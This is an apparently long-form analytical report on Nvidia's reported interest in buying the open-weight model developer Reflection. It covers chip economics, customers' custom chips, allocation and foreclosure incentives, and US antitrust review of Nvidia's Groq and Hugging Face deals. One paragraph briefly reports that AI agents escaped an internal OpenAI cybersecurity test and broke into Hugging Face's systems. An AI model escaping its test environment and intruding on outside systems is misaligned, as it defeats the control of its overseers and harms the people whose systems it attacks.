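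In the last case, a free model reduces Nvidia's sales by $15. This could happen if a company has a fixed amount of work, such as 10,000 insurance claims a month, and no use for more computing. Or it might spend the saving on engineers to install and maintain the open model.

For now, a chip shortage further weakens the argument. After Nvidia's August results, SiliconANGLE described supply as covering roughly 70% of demand. If customers want 100 servers and Nvidia can deliver 70, free models that raise demand to 110 only make the queue longer. Nvidia could charge more, but it could not ship more until its suppliers caught up. Birchtree's *NVIDIA is doing the iPhone thing* quotes Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, as saying that nobody will know the true demand for Nvidia's products until supply is abundant. Cheap complements are therefore mainly a way to prepare for when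 the shortage ends.

Nvidia benefits from free models no matter who makes them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral already publish weights at their own expense, and their models can all run on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia needs to pay for more only if it expects developers to release fewer models, or the models to become too weak to compete with closed ones. That could happen, because developers struggle to earn money from weights they give away. If Reflection stayed independent, its bill of $150 million a month might one day lead it to keep its best model closed.

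If Nvidia owned a model developer, it could accept losses on the model for the sake of chip sales. But it could also contract with a developer to release an open model, or publish one itself. It chose these cheaper routes for the base model it is building with Mistral and for Nemotron. NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* reports that people had downloaded Nemotron more than 45 million times from Hugging Face. The weakness of this alternative to ownership is Nemotron's quality, since a free model that fails at difficult work won't draw many customers away from closed ones.

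### Customers that design their own chips

The cloud companies and consumer internet groups in Nvidia's Hyperscale category accounted for 56% of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. When Nvidia began reporting them separately in May, Stratechery called them the customers with whom Nvidia was "fighting commoditization". They can treat a GPU as one interchangeable part in a system they design themselves, whereas smaller customers tend to buy Nvidia's chips, networking and software together.

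Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculated that Nvidia's sales to these large customers grew 13% in the July quarter, more slowly than before, and that the buyers making up the difference needed financing. Growth of 13% a quarter would still be about 63% a year. Because chips are in such short supply, the slowdown may also reflect how Nvidia divided them among customers, so it is weak evidence that the largest ones are leaving.

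Their plans for custom AI chips are better evidence. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Amazon announced the same month that nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Project Rainier, which it built for Anthropic. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom announced plans to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips between late 2026 and the end of 2029. By August 2026 the first of these designs was called Jalapeño, and The Information had run a column on why it might hurt Nvidia. Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 inference chip in January 2026. Meta designs its own MTIA chips, which it first used to rank and recommend posts.

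Most of these figures are plans or about a year old, so they show the direction of the shift better than its present size. If all 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips replaced Nvidia systems, Nvidia would lose about $350 billion of sales over several years, at Huang's figure of $35 billion a gigawatt. That is 27 times the price of Hugging Face. The actual loss would be smaller, because OpenAI needs more chips than Nvidia can deliver and will probably use many of its own in addition to Nvidia's.

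Open-weight models could protect Nvidia by spreading demand over more buyers. Unlike a bank or ministry that runs an open model, a few large laboratories that ran most of the world's AI could bargain hard over prices and afford to design their own chips. Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI* adds that TPUs are more specialised and harder to program than GPUs, and that engineers who know Nvidia's CUDA software are easier to hire. These advantages matter most to customers with small technical teams.

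But one developer provides very little of this protection. If Nvidia lost a tenth of its Hyperscale sales, it would need to replace $6 billion a quarter. Reflection owes SpaceX $450 million a quarter. If half of that covers Nvidia's equipment, as in the earlier illustration, Nvidia would need about 27 customers of Reflection's size to replace the lost sales. The protection has to come from thousands of companies using open models, including ones that Nvidia does not own.

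The protection is also limited, because Amazon and Google can run open models on their own chips. If Nvidia owned Reflection, it could tune the next model for its GPUs, but a large cloud company has the engineers to adapt that model to other chips within weeks.

A minority stake may achieve nearly as much as ownership. Parekh, in *Nvidia accelerating role as the AI Computing 'Kingmaker'*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that some companies depend so heavily on Nvidia's financial support that they have "essentially ruled out" other chips, although Nvidia does not forbid them. Ownership would mainly protect Nvidia if that dependence changed. If Amazon bought Reflection, for example, it could move the company's training to its own Trainium chips, and Nvidia's stake of about 9% would probably not be enough to stop the sale.

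### Designing chips and models together

Huang gave three reasons for Nvidia's work on open models on the Lex Fridman podcast in 2026, according to *Open-Source AI*, a set of online notes about the interview. The first was that building models serves as research for future hardware, because Nvidia learns how model designs are changing two or three years before the chips that will run them go on sale.

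Beam's training shows why this knowledge is useful. At the peak of reinforcement learning, the sandboxes needed about 84 virtual CPUs for each GPU. A chip maker that considered only pretraining would have expected far fewer. Nvidia also sells CPUs, so it would want to know this ratio early in the design of its next system.

However, Reflection disclosed the underlying figures while it was independent, and as a supplier and investor Nvidia could ask for more. Nvidia already works this way with Anthropic, which also uses chips from Google and Amazon. With Nemotron, Nvidia can try risky ideas, such as training in a 4-bit number format, without persuading another company to take the risk.

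Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a US developer of open-weight coding models, is the best evidence that Nvidia can acquire modelling skills without buying a developer. In August 2026 Nvidia paid Poolside $6 billion, according to Gear Live. It received a licence to Model Factory, Poolside's internal system for building models, and more than 100 Poolside engineers received offers to work on Nemotron. Nvidia also invested $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, which would give it about 7.7% of the company. Poolside kept its founders and can license the same software to others.

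The Poolside arrangement comes close to an acqui-hire, although Poolside told its shareholders that it was neither that nor an acquisition. It makes a purchase of Reflection harder to justify on technical grounds, because Nvidia had arranged to strengthen the Nemotron team two months before the reported talks, for about a quarter of Reflection's $25 billion valuation. Reflection's experience with very large reinforcement-learning runs may still be worth having, but Nvidia could seek it through a similar licence.

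Full ownership would give Nvidia exclusive use of a team's discoveries and the right to set its research programme, which would help it build the best model. But seeing the work of many laboratories is more useful for deciding what chips to build in 2029, and some of those laboratories may share less if Nvidia owns a competitor.

### Buyers that avoid Chinese models

Almost all of the most powerful open-weight models are Chinese, as Olson wrote just before Beam's release. *State of AI* found that Chinese open models handled an average of about 13% of tokens on OpenRouter over the year ending in November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Those figures are a year old and, like other counts from such platforms, probably overstate use by large companies.

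Banks and the Pentagon are reluctant to use Chinese models because of security risks, according to Olson, and Reflection is one of several Western developers that hope to supply them. Hedge funds and trading firms are also eager to build private systems from their closely guarded data. Olson reports that a weaker open model combined with good company data can sometimes match the most expensive closed systems.

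The Trump administration hopes that Reflection will become an American rival to cheap Chinese open models such as DeepSeek, according to Constantin's summary of the *Financial Times* report. This hope could lead to government contracts or make officials more receptive to a deal, but it does not commit any agency to buy Beam, which still trails the best Chinese models.

An incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows both the demand and the difficulty of meeting it. AI agents that had escaped from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory, as Parekh recounts. Delangue said the experience had convinced the company that it needed open models and was the reason for approaching Nvidia. The best available model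 that would do the job was Chinese, and a Western developer will have to match its quality to win customers who have no rule against Chinese models.

Nvidia could serve this market without owning Reflection. A bank needs some assurance that its supplier will still exist in five years, and Nvidia could help provide that assurance by investing more in Reflection, renting capacity for it or guaranteeing its leases. Nvidia could also offer its own Nemotron models, or leave the market to Meta and Amazon, whose open models are American too.

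Nvidia's ownership of a model developer would be a drawback for some customers. Governments outside the United States often want open models so that they depend less on any single foreign company, and they would depend more on Nvidia if it supplied the model as well as the chips.

Nvidia's political difficulties could also limit what it adds to Reflection. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Show Must Go On’ in AI. Nvidia, Amazon & OpenAI* that Huang met leaders of the House committees on foreign affairs and China on 1 December 2026, apologised for serious mistakes and denied giving sensitive information to a suspected Chinese spy. Fortune had already run a headline declaring his influence on US AI policy over. Reflection may find it easier to sell to the Pentagon as an independent company.

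### The open letter on open weights

Huang was at the height of that influence on 24 July 2026, when he used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a three-page letter to policymakers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies. He wrote that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity, spread innovation and allow "sovereignty", meaning that countries can run AI under their own control. But he added, in a post that The State of AI quotes, "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models."

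In the letter, the companies compared limits on open weights with the restrictions that some people had feared for open-source software in the 1980s (Lichtenberg, 2026). They argued that open weights would increase competition and extend American leadership in technology. They also accepted, in the text Microsoft published, that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", which probably refers to forms of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial rules for such cases, without sweeping restrictions on distillation itself.

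The letter's timing suggests a more immediate purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that it came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The companies did not mention China, but they asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models".

Critics pointed to the signatories' interests. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the original group sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft's cloud does sell access to OpenAI's. Many sold chips, servers or cloud services that become more useful when good models are free. The longer list on Microsoft's website also includes AMD, Amazon and 1789 Capital, a Reflection investor. Google and OpenAI later signed too, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out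 that Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed models. Their support is harder to explain by self-interest, which in any case does not make the argument wrong.

A more substantial reply is that attackers can download the same open models that defenders use. The Hugging Face incident supports Huang's claim that defenders need models they control, but one incident is not enough to show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers.

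The letter is also evidence about Nvidia's motives. Nvidia campaigned against restrictions that could have removed the strongest competitors to Nemotron and Beam, which are Chinese. A company that mainly wanted to sell its own models should have welcomed such restrictions. Nvidia's opposition fits the interests of a chip maker that profits from every popular open model, including Chinese ones. But Nvidia may also have feared that restrictions would spread to American open models, so the letter does not rule out that it wants to own some of them.

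### Creating demand without a model business

Nvidia may instead want many companies to build and use AI, and have little interest in running its own model business. Jason Hiner, editor of the newsletter The Deep View, argues this in *Why Nvidia chose open models to reshape AI*. He writes that Nvidia's models are meant to help companies that cannot afford to develop their own, because more AI products mean more demand for GPUs. Briski, an Nvidia executive, told Hiner that nobody should want a single winner, because "then they decide all the rules".

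This explains why Nvidia gives Nemotron away and invests in developers that compete with it and with one another. It also explains why Huang recommends closed models, which run largely on Nvidia's chips anyway. A plan to own the best models does not explain these choices.

Parekh lists five ways Nvidia supports open models: it funds developers, brings them together in the Nemotron Coalition, lobbies for them, forms alliances with them and, since the Hugging Face agreement, buys companies. The first four cost less than buying Reflection and leave Nvidia free to work with every developer. Owning Hugging Face is also compatible with working with every developer, because it distributes everyone's models.

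Reflection fits less well, because owning it would tie Nvidia to one developer, with about $25 billion at stake and a large computing bill. Nvidia might accept this if it decided that Nemotron could not catch up even with help from Poolside's engineers, or if another buyer was about to acquire Reflection and move it off Nvidia's chips. Otherwise, a larger stake or more computing power would serve most of the same purposes, and Nvidia was discussing both in October.

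## Does this put Nvidia in conflict with customers that build models?

Nvidia already competes with some of its largest chip customers, because anyone can use its Nemotron models instead of theirs. Nemotron is too weak to worry them much, but buying Reflection would intensify the competition, since Reflection wants to win business customers from the developers of closed models.

At least seven important users of Nvidia's chips sell or release their own models. A strong free model from Nvidia would affect them differently.

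| Customer | Main models | How it gets Nvidia's chips | Likely effect of a strong free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT, mostly closed | Mostly rents from cloud companies | Loses sales when users switch |
| Anthropic | Claude, closed | Rents from cloud companies | Loses sales when users switch |
| Google | Gemini, closed; Gemma, open-weight | Buys | Loses some Gemini sales but can charge for hosting the free model |
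| Microsoft | Its own MAI models; also sells access to OpenAI's | Buys, and rents some capacity | Loses some model sales but can charge for hosting |
| Amazon | Nova, closed; Ergo, open-weight | Buys | Can charge for hosting |
| Meta | Muse, including open-weight versions | Buys | Little direct loss, since it lives on advertising |
| SpaceX | Grok, mostly closed | Buys or leases | Loses some Grok sales but earns rent from other developers |

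OpenAI and Anthropic have the most to lose, because they earn most of their money from selling access to models. The cloud companies could even profit from a better free model if Nvidia kept supplying them with chips to run it.

### How much Nvidia depends on its largest buyers

Nvidia reported that one direct customer accounted for 16% of its revenue, or about $15.4 billion, in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Over the first half of the fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, about $78 billion in total. Nvidia does not name them, and some may be manufacturers that build servers for cloud companies. Many of these manufacturers are based in Taiwan, and buyers with headquarters there made up 28% of revenue in the July quarter. For the previous fiscal year, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese buyers came from end customers in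 the United States and Europe.

Orders from a single direct customer can swing widely. Companies have to disclose customers that provide 10% or more of revenue, so at least two of the three large buyers must have fallen below that level in the July quarter. At least one of those two bought roughly $17 billion of products in the April quarter but less than $10 billion in the July quarter. Such a drop is poor evidence of a quarrel, because it may only mean that a large delivery was complete or that a cloud company had switched to another manufacturer.

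The end users matter more for the conflict over models. Nvidia wrote that some indirect customers each represent 10% or more of its revenue. It also estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That company is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

Nvidia now depends less on the largest cloud and internet companies. Their share of its data-centre revenue fell from 69% in the October quarter of 2025, by Nvidia's restated figures, to 56% a year later. The real fall in dependence is probably smaller, because these companies also rent capacity from specialised AI clouds, and Nvidia counts chip sales for that capacity in its other data-centre group.

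### Who gets scarce chips

When Nvidia cannot fill every order, it has to decide which customers wait. If it owned Reflection, it could delay chip shipments to Reflection's competitors and blame the shortage, and they would struggle to prove that the delay was deliberate.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia has delayed a customer's order to help its own models. Huang told analysts in February 2024, "We allocate fairly", but Nvidia does not publish its allocation rules. Around the same time Jonathan Ross, then head of the chip start-up Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* that buyers kept their meetings with Groq quiet because they feared Nvidia would find out and slow their orders. Ross was selling a competing chip, and the fear he described had nothing to do with models. But customers who believe Nvidia might punish them may change their behaviour even if it never does.

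In May 2025, after Anthropic had called for tighter export controls on chips, an Nvidia spokesperson accused it of telling "tall tales" about smugglers. Six months later, Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, which committed to use Nvidia systems. The dispute did not prevent the deal, but this is limited evidence of how Nvidia treats critics, because it had a strong reason to be generous to Anthropic, which relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips.

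Nvidia's sales figures are harder to interpret. In the year to October 2026, revenue from the Hyperscale group grew 71%, while revenue from all other data-centre buyers grew 195%, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia could be steering chips away from large companies that build their own models and chips, but new demand from start-ups and governments, some of which Nvidia helps finance, would have the same effect. Between the July and October quarters, Hyperscale revenue grew faster than the rest, by 23% compared with 18%, so there is no steady shift away from the largest customers.

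### Prices, terms and early access

Nvidia negotiates prices with its large customers privately, so outsiders cannot check whether companies with their own models pay more. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the January quarter. Rising costs are therefore enough to explain the change in pricing.

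Nvidia received $15.6 billion of advance payments from customers in the first half of the fiscal year, about twice as much as a year earlier. It did not disclose in its filing who paid or what they got in return. In a shortage, paying early may help a customer get supplies sooner. That would favour rich companies over poor ones, whether or not they build models.

Nvidia openly treats customers differently when it helps them obtain credit. It offers guarantees to AI clouds and model developers that lack the credit to secure data centres on their own, but expects large cloud companies to arrange their own land and power. OpenAI benefits most, through the $105 billion guarantee for its Ohio site. OpenAI is also the best known of Reflection's competitors, so the guarantee suggests that Nvidia is not trying to hold them back.

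Early access to new hardware is easier to observe. Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin systems in the October quarter, and *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as partners already running them. Google and Microsoft got early access even though both build models and design chips.

The list does not prove that Nvidia favors some customers, though a suspicious customer might point out that it includes CoreWeave and Nebius, in which Nvidia owns shares, and omits Amazon and Meta. Nvidia did not publish how many systems each partner received, and a customer can be late because its building is not ready. The systems come as complete racks, and Blackwood notes that power and cooling increasingly determine how much work such equipment can do.

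### What Nvidia can learn from orders

Nvidia learns a good deal about its customers' plans by selling them chips. It uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate how much each indirect customer buys, so it may know which laboratory will use a server that a Taiwanese manufacturer has ordered. The Ohio guarantee also gives it a timetable for part of OpenAI's expansion. Customers that help Nvidia plan future chips may have to reveal what kinds of models they expect to run.

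Suppose Nvidia owned Reflection, and Reflection learned that a competitor would receive 100,000 GPUs in March. Reflection might guess that the competitor would release a much larger model in the autumn, and bring its own release forward to August. Its sales staff could also offer the competitor's clients long contracts before the larger model came out.

This is conjecture, as nobody has shown that Nvidia's sales staff pass such information to the Nemotron team. But misuse would be hard to detect because it wouldn't delay orders or change prices. Customers can ask for confidentiality clauses, or rent from a cloud company that combines many tenants' needs in one order.

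### Competing for business users

Competition for business users is the most visible part of the conflict. Olson described a US open-weight model running on Nvidia's GPUs as a cheaper alternative to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Reflection would sell that combination as an "AI factory". A hedge fund that builds a private system on Beam, for example, might spend less on Claude.

The amounts are probably small so far. Open-weight models account for little corporate use. Surge AI's tests showed that Beam is a weak substitute for the best closed models on difficult office work, so companies that need the better results will keep paying for those models.

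Reflection would also compete with the cloud companies, which sell their own services for adapting and running models. But it would still need data centres like theirs to serve many of its clients, so Microsoft or Amazon could lose a consulting contract to Reflection and still earn money by renting it the machines.

### When would withholding chips pay?

In the worst case, Nvidia could withhold chips from a laboratory to help its own models, a practice economists call foreclosure. Nvidia would gain from this if the extra profit from its models exceeded the profit lost on chips.

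The numbers in this example are invented. A batch of chips costs $25 to make and sells for $100, so Nvidia earns $75 by selling it. A rival laboratory would use the batch to serve $200 of business. If Nvidia withholds the chips, the laboratory loses that business, and a fifth of it ($40) moves to a closed model that Nvidia owns. Nvidia keeps half of that as profit, so it gains $20 by withholding the chips.

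If chips are plentiful, Nvidia cannot find another buyer for the batch and gives up $75 to gain $20. If chips are scarce, another customer takes the batch at almost the same price, so Nvidia might give up only $5 for the same $20 and come out $15 ahead.

If Nvidia gives the weights away, it loses the $20 gain, because customers who switch to the free model pay nothing for it. They still need chips to run the model, but in a shortage Nvidia is already selling all the chips it can make, so withholding the batch would leave Nvidia $5 worse off.

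Paid services restore some of Nvidia's incentive to withhold. Suppose the customers who switch pay Nvidia $16 to install the free model and adapt it to their data, and half of that is profit. Nvidia gains $8 and loses $5, so withholding is profitable again, but only slightly.

| Invented case | Profit lost on chips | Profit gained in models | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful chips, closed model | $75 | $20 | −$55 |
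| Scarce chips, closed model | $5 | $20 | +$15 |
| Scarce chips, free weights, no services | $5 | $0 | −$5 |
| Scarce chips, free weights, paid services | $5 | $8 | +$3 |
| Plentiful chips, free weights, paid services | $75 | $8 | −$67 |

The example simplifies the cases where chips are plentiful. The laboratory could buy from AMD or Google instead and keep most of its business, which would reduce Nvidia's gain. But some of the business the laboratory lost would go to other laboratories that use Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia would recover part of the $75.

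The table also leaves out later orders. Suppose the laboratory responds by buying two future batches from another supplier once chips are plentiful again. Nvidia then loses another $150. A 10% chance of that response costs Nvidia $15 on average, which cancels the gain in the closed-model case. With free weights and paid services, a 2% chance cancels the gain of $3.

Nvidia has a lot of future business to protect. At Nvidia's average margin, the $60.1 billion of Hyperscale sales in the October quarter produced about $45 billion of gross profit, 1.8 times Reflection's last valuation. If Hyperscale customers moved 5% of their purchases elsewhere for a year, Nvidia would lose about $9 billion of gross profit. Reflection is unlikely to earn that much from services soon.

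Nvidia would also find it hard to withhold chips from a single lab. OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their Nvidia capacity from cloud companies, which decide how to divide it among their tenants. Nvidia might have to send fewer chips to Microsoft or Oracle, which would anger them and might not hurt the lab.

Small delays are a more realistic danger than a refusal to sell. In a shortage, Nvidia loses almost nothing by delivering a batch six weeks late, and the customer may not be able to tell favouritism from an ordinary production problem. The temptation to delay should weaken as supply improves. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, which suggests it plans to make many more chips.

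### SpaceX as Reflection's landlord and competitor

SpaceX already supplies a developer whose models compete with its own. It offers Grok to the public and rents Nvidia machines at its Memphis data centre to Reflection, which used them to train Beam, as Riley reports.

The same test shows why SpaceX might accept this. If it evicted Reflection, it would lose $150 million a month until it found another tenant, though that might not take long while capacity is scarce. It would also gain very little, because Beam's weights are public and other companies could keep hosting the model. The contract runs through 2029, which presumably limits SpaceX's options, although the terms on delays and early termination are private.

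If Nvidia bought Reflection, SpaceX would be buying chips from Nvidia and renting them back to an Nvidia subsidiary whose models compete with Grok. Nvidia would also own shares in SpaceX. Nvidia could delay SpaceX's next order, and SpaceX could be slow to repair the machines it rents to Reflection. SpaceX might also be able to tell from the machines' power use when Reflection starts a large training run. Because each company could hurt the other, both would have a reason to deal fairly.

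Similar arrangements are common in AI. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic while Gemini competes with Claude, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models alongside its own. Model developers evidently accept suppliers that compete with them when they need the compute. Anthropic is less dependent on any one supplier than most, because it can use chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A conflict of interest would be a greater risk for a developer whose software runs only on Nvidia's GPUs.

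### What became of DGX Cloud

Nvidia has competed with its cloud customers before. In March 2023 it launched DGX Cloud, a service that rented out AI machines with Nvidia's software and technical support. Nvidia rented the capacity from cloud companies, beginning with Oracle, rather than building data centres for the service. Prices started at $36,999 a month for a machine with eight GPUs, or about $6.30 per GPU-hour. Oracle still earned money from the machines, but Nvidia dealt with the customer and had the best chance of selling it something else.

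Amazon refused to take part at first. Dave Brown, an executive in its cloud business, told Reuters in June 2023 that Nvidia had approached the company, but that the business model made little sense for Amazon. Amazon agreed to host the service that November.

DGX Cloud never became a serious rival to Amazon's cloud. In September 2025 The Information reported that Nvidia was stepping back from trying to compete and using the capacity mainly for its own researchers. Nvidia's filings fit this account. In 2024 Nvidia expected its cloud contracts to support both its research and DGX Cloud, but in July 2026 it gave only its own research and development as their purpose.

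Price is one likely reason for the retreat. Nvidia had to pay its hosts and then add its own margin, while the hosts could rent out similar machines directly. In June 2025 Amazon cut some prices for Nvidia machines by up to 45%. Nvidia also had good reason to avoid offending the companies that bought most of its chips. The public evidence does not show which reason mattered more.

Nvidia has since entered the cloud business less directly, through its AI cloud agreements with smaller cloud companies, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft still face competitors that Nvidia backs. Nvidia warns investors that it may be unable to use or resell all the capacity it has promised to buy. If demand fell, it might have to look for its own cloud customers again, while the large cloud companies also had idle machines.

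Nvidia's retreat from DGX Cloud suggests that it will give up a side business rather than endanger chip sales. That retreat was relatively easy because Nvidia's own researchers could use the machines. Leaving Reflection would be harder once Nvidia had spent about $25 billion and taken over contracts with ministries and companies.

### What customers and Nvidia have said

None of the seven companies in the table is known to have objected publicly to Nvidia buying Reflection. Their silence is weak evidence that they don't mind, since they all depend on Nvidia for chips and the talks may not lead to a deal. Amazon's early refusal to host DGX Cloud remains the clearest example of a large customer resisting competition from Nvidia.

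Nvidia presents open and closed models as complementary, and Huang even recommended closed models when he announced the Hugging Face deal. In its July filing, Nvidia warned that open models could reduce demand for its products if people ran them mainly on competitors' platforms. It also disclosed that competition authorities in five jurisdictions, including the United States and China, had asked about its "efforts to allocate supply" and its investments in model developers. Nvidia acknowledged that such requests could harm its relationships with customers, though they do not show that it did anything wrong.

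Outside observers have been more direct about the competition. Olson wrote that Reflection's model could threaten both Chinese developers and the US AI giants, and expected Reflection's close ties to Nvidia to draw more attention to open-weight models. The article came out a day before Reflection unveiled Beam. Surge AI's results, which came well after that, make the threat to the US companies look more distant.

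No customer is known to have changed its buying because Nvidia owns or funds model developers. The Hyperscale group spent $11.4 billion more in the quarter when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face than in the previous quarter. These companies had probably ordered most of the chips months earlier, so their spending is weak evidence of how they viewed the deal.

Nvidia's forecast is not much more informative. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the January quarter, which has an extra week. Revenue per week would grow by only about 4%, after 20% in the October quarter. Lost orders could explain the slower growth, but so could a shortage of parts or a forecast set low so that Nvidia can beat it.

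Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all announced custom AI chips before the Reflection talks, and lower costs and a more secure supply were sufficient reasons to do so. Custom chips are also the obvious protection for a customer that distrusts Nvidia. If Nvidia does buy Reflection, though, customers may first react in ways that do not appear in sales figures, such as telling Nvidia's engineers less about their next model.

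## Could competition authorities block or reshape such deals?

Customers who distrust Nvidia can complain in confidence to competition authorities, which can demand internal documents and try to stop a purchase. In the United States, either the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles each deal, and the agency needs a court order to block it.

### From notice to court

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The agency challenging a deal has to show that harm is likely, but not that it is certain.

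Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, both companies must notify the agencies before completing most deals above a threshold that changes each year and was $133.9 million for 2026. They then wait 30 days and can close the deal if the agencies do nothing. If officials have doubts, they issue a "second request" for documents and data, which can take months to answer. Once both companies have complied, they usually have to wait another 30 days. The agency can then drop the case, negotiate conditions or sue.

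Large investigations commonly take about a year. In that time Reflection would owe SpaceX $1.8 billion in rent and would have to find the money without an owner's help, which makes a faster kind of deal attractive.

Completing a deal doesn't end the legal risk. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, an agency can still sue after taking no action during the waiting period. Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, bought the cancer-test developer Grail in 2021 while the FTC was challenging the purchase, and divested it in 2024 after orders from the FTC and the European Commission. But late challenges are hard to win. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and lost in November 2025.

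### Which Reflection deals would need notice?

The reported options for Reflection would fall under these rules in different ways.

| Option | Advance notice in the US? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the whole company | Yes | The price would be far above the threshold |
| Larger stake | Probably | Nvidia's holding would pass a higher threshold |
| Chips or computing power sold for cash | No | An ordinary sale is exempt |
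| Chips or computing power in exchange for voting shares | Probably | The law looks at the shares Nvidia receives |
| Acqui-hire with a non-exclusive licence | Probably not | Nvidia would acquire neither shares nor exclusive rights |

Minority investors have to file again when a new purchase takes their holding past certain thresholds, one of which was about $1.34 billion in 2026. Nvidia's stake is already worth more than that at Reflection's last valuation, so even a modest purchase of more voting shares could require a filing. The law exempts passive investors with up to 10% of a company, but Nvidia would struggle to call itself passive because its Nemotron models compete with Reflection's. It could postpone the filing by lending Reflection money that converts into shares later.

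An acqui-hire avoids the filing because the law covers purchases of voting shares and assets, not the hiring of employees. The FTC treats an exclusive licence as an asset, since the seller gives up its own right to use the technology, but not a non-exclusive licence, which lets the seller keep that right.

The FTC's rules limit this route. Companies must disregard any device they use "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Suppose Nvidia paid Reflection $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired 200 of its 230 employees, and Reflection passed the money to its shareholders. Investigators would ask what the $20 billion had bought. Beam's weights are already free under the Apache licence, so Nvidia would have to be paying for Reflection's private training software and data, or for its staff.

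Britain's rules leave less room for such a structure. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the model developer Inflection and licensed its technology. That September, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled that the arrangement counted as a merger because Microsoft had acquired a team with its know-how. The CMA cleared the deal, as it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

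### The Groq licence

Nvidia's agreement with Groq is the main US test of this route. Groq, which designs inference chips and runs a cloud service on them, announced a non-exclusive licence to Nvidia on 24 December 2025. Its founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its chief operating officer, Sunny Madra, left for Nvidia with other staff. Axios reported a few days later that about 90% of Groq's employees were expected to move, and that shareholders would receive payments based on a $20 billion price.

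Groq stayed legally independent and kept its cloud business, and its finance chief became chief executive. Huang told Nvidia's staff at the time that Nvidia was not acquiring the company.

The price of Nvidia's Groq deal is uncertain. It was first reported at $20 billion, but Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. Either figure is more than twice Groq's earlier valuation of about $7 billion.

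On 9 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had chosen this structure to escape antitrust scrutiny. According to Reuters, the department opened the inquiry shortly after the announcement in December and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the deal was "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

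The department could fine Nvidia if it found a violation, but the newspaper's sources did not expect it to undo the deal, according to *规避反垄断审查？*, a summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The sources also said the department had reached no conclusion and might find nothing wrong.

A fine for failing to notify would be trivial for Nvidia. The maximum is about $53,000 a day, or $19 million for a full year. That is around 0.1% of the reported price, and Nvidia earned $19 million about every 40 minutes in the October quarter. A finding against Nvidia would matter more than the fine because of its effect on later deals. Lawyers would have to treat a similar licence from Reflection as notifiable, and officials might re-examine the $6 billion agreement with Poolside, which also combined a licence with job offers.

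The facts support both sides. Nvidia can point out that Groq still serves customers and can license its designs to others. It can also point to its part in a $350 million funding round for Groq, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to leave the company as a shell. But if Axios was right about the staff and the payments, employees and shareholders were treated much as they would have been in a sale.

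The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that his agency had already begun examining whether companies designed such deals to evade review. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked both agencies to investigate several, including Groq's, and called them mergers in all but name. Political ties could also make a challenge less likely. 许 notes that Groq's investors include 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The firm has also invested in Reflection.

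The inquiry had widened by late October. Officials were asking whether Nvidia had offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, which summarises a Reuters report. If Nvidia has used the chip shortage to sell its other products, regulators have more reason to fear that it would also use it to promote models such as Reflection's. By early December the Justice Department had not announced any finding.

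### Where the review of Hugging Face stands

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is a conventional acquisition, so the companies cannot avoid US merger review. Reuters reported that, besides the concern about control of a key distribution point, Justice Department officials were asking in October whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. These questions are known only from Reuters' two sources. EconoTimes noted that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the questions.

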